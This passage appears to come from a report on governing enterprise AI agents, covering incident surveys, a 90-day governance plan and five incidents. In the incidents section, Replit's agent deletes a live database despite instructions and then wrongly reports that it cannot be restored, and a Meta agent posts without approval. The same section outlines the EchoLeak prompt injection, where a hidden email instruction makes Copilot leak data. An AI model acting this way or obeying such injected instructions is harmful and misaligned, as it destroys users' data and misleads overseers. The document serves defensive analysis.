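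Survey figures on monitoring depend heavily on how the question is worded. A company that samples its logs once a week might count as monitoring its agents in one survey but not in another. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites a survey of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Only 21% could see what their agents were doing as they ran. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 49% of organisations can audit every agent action, while 70% let agents act without human sign-off.

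Shutdown plans look weakest of all. In ISACA's poll, 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it could do so within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds that 39% didn't know whether a documented shutdown process existed. Many respondents are auditors or privacy specialists who would never carry out a shutdown themselves, so "don't know" doesn't always mean that there is no plan. Even so, 20% didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, which a company should settle before an incident.

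Spending is fairly modest. About a quarter of the companies in VentureBeat's survey put more than 10% of their security budget into agents, and a third put in 5% or less.

### How common incidents are

Estimates of the share of organisations that have had an incident involving AI range from 13% to 98%. *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026), which was supported by the data-protection company Rubrik, gives the highest figure and counts any "disruptive" incident related to an agent. The lowest figure, from IBM (2025), covers only breaches of AI models or applications.

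Other surveys fall in between. Enterprise DNA reports on one by AvePoint, which sells data governance software. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers another result from the EMA survey. According to Claw Times, the security company Zenity paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and helped write the questions.

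| Survey and sponsor | Sample and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvePoint | 750 IT leaders; published June 2026 | An agent-related security breach in the past 12 months | 88% |
| Gravitee | 919 executives and practitioners; 2026 | An agent security incident in the past 12 months | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 professionals; January 2026 | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
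| EMA, for Cequence | 202 leaders; published August 2026 | An agent acted beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| VentureBeat | 107 companies; June 2026 | A confirmed agent incident or a near miss | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 professionals; September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| IBM | 600 organisations that had a breach; published July 2025 | A breach of AI models or applications | 13% |

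These figures are unstable, even between Gravitee's own surveys. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers newer Gravitee research, published in November, in which about half of firms reported incidents, down from 88% within a year. The drop more likely reflects different questions or respondents than a sudden improvement in security.

In VentureBeat's survey, 18% of companies reported a confirmed agent incident, and 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught before it did harm. People often quote the combined figure of 54% as the share of companies that have had an incident, as VentureBeat's own headline does. That total is also slightly too high, because the survey's other percentages fit 57 affected companies out of 107, which is 53%. The 54% seems to come from adding two rounded numbers.

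The companies also chose to take part, and VentureBeat calls the results directional. Even if the sample had been random, 19 confirmed incidents among 107 companies would be consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 26%.

None of these surveys measures the chance that a particular agent will cause a serious loss, which the budget calculation needs. A company may run dozens of agents, and an "incident" may cost almost nothing. If a typical company in VentureBeat's survey ran 20 agents (an invented number), a confirmed-incident rate of 18% a year would be about 1% per agent. By this rough measure, too, the support agent's assumed 5% is high.

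### How security teams organise the work

Early in 2026, more than 30 security chiefs met weekly through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a members' network, to work out how companies could adopt agents safely. Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, introduced the result in July. The published part, CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), includes a 90-day plan with six steps in each month:

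- **Days 1–30:** write a charter, form a governance team, list current AI use, define risk tiers, draft a policy on acceptable use, and pick candidates for pilots.
- **Days 31–60:** settle the review process, choose security controls, require logging, set rules for identity and access, train staff according to their roles, and start controlled pilots.
- **Days 61–90:** review the pilots, approve the first production uses, connect monitoring to the security operations centre, launch a dashboard for executives, rehearse an incident, and publish a roadmap for the next quarter.

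This plan sets up a programme for all of a company's agents, while the 12-week calendar covers one review of the support agent. A company starting from nothing could use the support agent as one of its pilots, to test the new review process on a real case.

The plan gets the order mostly right, with the inventory and risk tiers before the controls, and pilots before production. Under the plan, security chiefs should also treat each agent as an identity with an owner, permissions and logs, and require stronger approval and rollback as autonomy grows.

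But none of the 18 steps is a security test by people trying to break the agent. A company could include one in its review process, but a busy team that follows the list literally might not. The plan also puts the incident rehearsal after the first production approvals, though it would be better to hold it before them. The alliance keeps its more detailed templates, including one for an emergency stop, for paying subscribers, and it doesn't report results from any company that has followed the plan.

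Security chiefs commonly worry that AI agents have too much access. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes them rethinking basic security habits and adding guardrails so that agents with excessive privileges don't cause unintended harm.

Few companies publish their approval process, but the Brazilian bank Bradesco has described part of its own. Markovic (2026) reports the example in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, citing a study by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The bank's chief data officer, Rafael Cavalcanti, built a decision tree with three questions: does the project use personal data, does it run in real time or in batches, and does it need a person's involvement? Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls.

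Three yes-or-no questions give only eight combinations, so a project team can find its controls in minutes. The support agent uses personal data, runs live and needs a human for refunds. As described, though, the tree's questions don't cover what the system can change or send. The answers would be the same for a support agent that can email anyone and one that can reply only to the address on file. A company that copies the idea should add the intake form's question about the most serious thing the agent can do alone.

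AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and found that some still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects on work that takes days. When approval for a two-week experiment took a month, some teams stopped asking for it. AWS sells the platforms these teams use, so it gains from faster approvals, but the complaint is consistent with OpenAI's warning that strict controls drive people to less governed tools. The study also supports releasing agents in stages, and compares a new agent to an employee on probation.

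### Five incidents

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an attacker steal private data by sending the victim a single email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant would retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. The victim's browser would then request the image, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

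A customer's pre-launch review would probably not have caught EchoLeak. The attack got past several of Microsoft's protections in turn, which customers couldn't inspect. But a review could have limited the possible damage by reducing the number of files Copilot could search.

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The tokens gave them Drift's permission to read its customers' Salesforce records, so they did not have to fool a language model. They then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft later traced the theft to intruders who had got into its code repositories months earlier.

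No questionnaire would have revealed those intruders, and the vendor hadn't noticed them either. But a buyer reviewing the chat agent's access could have asked why it needed a token that could export so many records, and whether that token worked from any computer. The identity company Okta reported that the attackers had also tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. That control is inexpensive, and a reviewer can test it in a few minutes.

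In a more straightforward failure in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application and had told it not to change anything without permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

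A pre-launch review would almost certainly have caught this problem. Only an instruction protected the database, and the agent's credentials allowed it to delete the data. A reviewer who tried a deletion on a test copy would have seen it succeed. However, Lemkin was experimenting on his own and had no security team to run such a test.

In March 2026 an agent's advice led to sensitive data at Meta being exposed to employees who weren't allowed to see it. According to press accounts, an engineer asked the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which exposed the data for about two hours.

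A review might have required approval before the agent could post. But many reviewers would have rated an internal forum post as harmless, because the agent didn't change any permissions itself. The test for exploitation of human trust is the most likely to reveal the danger.

Soon afterwards Mercor, a startup that supplies experts to train AI models, confirmed a breach through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to many different models. Attackers had published altered versions of the library that stole credentials from the machines that installed them. Reviewers checking the library before launch would have examined an earlier, clean version and rightly approved it. To prevent this kind of breach, a company has to keep the library at a specific version, wait before installing updates, and give the software only credentials that expire quickly.

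OODA Loop traces both the Meta and Mercor incidents to companies monitoring agents without enforcing limits, or enforcing limits without isolating the agents. Isolation would have helped Mercor, because the malicious code in the altered library could have stolen fewer credentials. It's less clear that isolation would have helped Meta, where a person carried out the harmful step.

### Permissions, vendors and later changes

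Excessive permissions played a large part in the Replit and Drift incidents. Permissions didn't cause the EchoLeak flaw, but they determined how much it could have exposed. They are the part of the problem that a buyer can fix alone, and checking them is the cheapest part of the support agent's review.

Three of the five incidents originated with suppliers: Microsoft for EchoLeak, Salesloft for Drift and the LiteLLM library for Mercor. Buyers had little chance of finding these weaknesses in advance. They could only limit what the supplier's product could reach and prepare to disconnect it.

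The altered library is the clearest case of a change after approval. Drift is similar in that a customer could have approved it long before the intruders arrived.

A pre-launch review would therefore probably have prevented one of the five incidents and reduced the damage in two or three others. Five well-known cases are not a representative sample, though, because incidents become public when they are dramatic, affect many companies or involve a famous name. A support agent that sends one customer's invoice to another may never appear in the news.

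Some incidents may go unnoticed even inside the company. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems, experts worried that agents could be doing similar things within businesses without anybody knowing. One of those experts runs an AI security company, but the worry is reasonable because only about half of organisations can audit every action.

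An access review can also miss a problem that testing would find. In CIO's *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026), a tester describes attacking a company's internal IT support agent. The agent could read support tickets, policy documents and the staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Every permission was set correctly and every tool call followed the rules, yet within two hours of a routine access request, the agent had pieced together a confidential reorganisation that nobody involved was cleared to discuss.

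This agent would have passed the usual check for tools that read sensitive data and tools that send it out, since it had no way to send anything. It leaked information by combining facts that were harmless separately and showing the result to the wrong employee. A company should therefore also check who can read an agent's drafts and whether those people have access to all of its sources.

### Whether reviews reduce incidents

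The evidence that reviews reduce incidents is weak. None of the surveys above compares similar companies with and without a pre-launch review, and the differences they report have other possible explanations.

VentureBeat found that 47 of 74 companies whose agents shared credentials (63.5%) had an incident or near miss, compared with 9 of 22 companies where every agent had its own identity (40.9%). The difference is large, but with so few companies it could be chance. If separate identities made no difference, a gap this wide would still appear between 5% and 10% of the time. Companies that give every agent its own identity may also be more careful in other ways, or run fewer agents.

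In IBM's 2026 study, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That figure means little without the rate among the other organisations. Only 40% of all the organisations used such controls. If both figures measure the same thing, and about a fifth of the organisations had an AI-related breach, then roughly half of those without one also lacked controls. The difference between 92% and about 50% would be substantial, but the two questions may not match, and people who have just had a breach are more likely to judge their old controls inadequate. The study also has no companies without any breach for comparison.

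Company size can make security controls look harmful. In the UK government's survey, 76% of large businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21% of the smallest. Large businesses were also more likely to report a breach or attack in the past year (69% compared with 42%), because they have more to attack and more staff to detect attacks. A company that reviews its agents carefully may likewise report more incidents than one that never checks its logs.

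Incidents also lead companies to buy security tools. In VentureBeat's survey, 42% of companies that had had an incident or near miss planned to adopt, add or replace such tools within 90 days, compared with 14% of the others. A survey taken a few months later might therefore show that companies with past incidents have better tools than the rest.

The evidence for individual controls is better than the evidence for the whole review. When a mail server refuses an outside address, anyone can see that the email didn't leave. Okta's blocked token is similar evidence, since the same attackers succeeded with the same kind of token elsewhere. Both cases show that an individual control can prevent a particular loss, but neither shows that a $60,000 review is worth its price.

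A company with many agents could learn more by reviewing comparable ones in a random order and counting how often each attempts something forbidden before and after its review. Serious leaks are too rare to measure this way. If a review cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 2%, a study would need nearly 600 reviewed agents and as many unreviewed ones, all running for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable agents, so evidence on whether reviews prevent leaks will probably have to come from insurers or from companies that pool their records.
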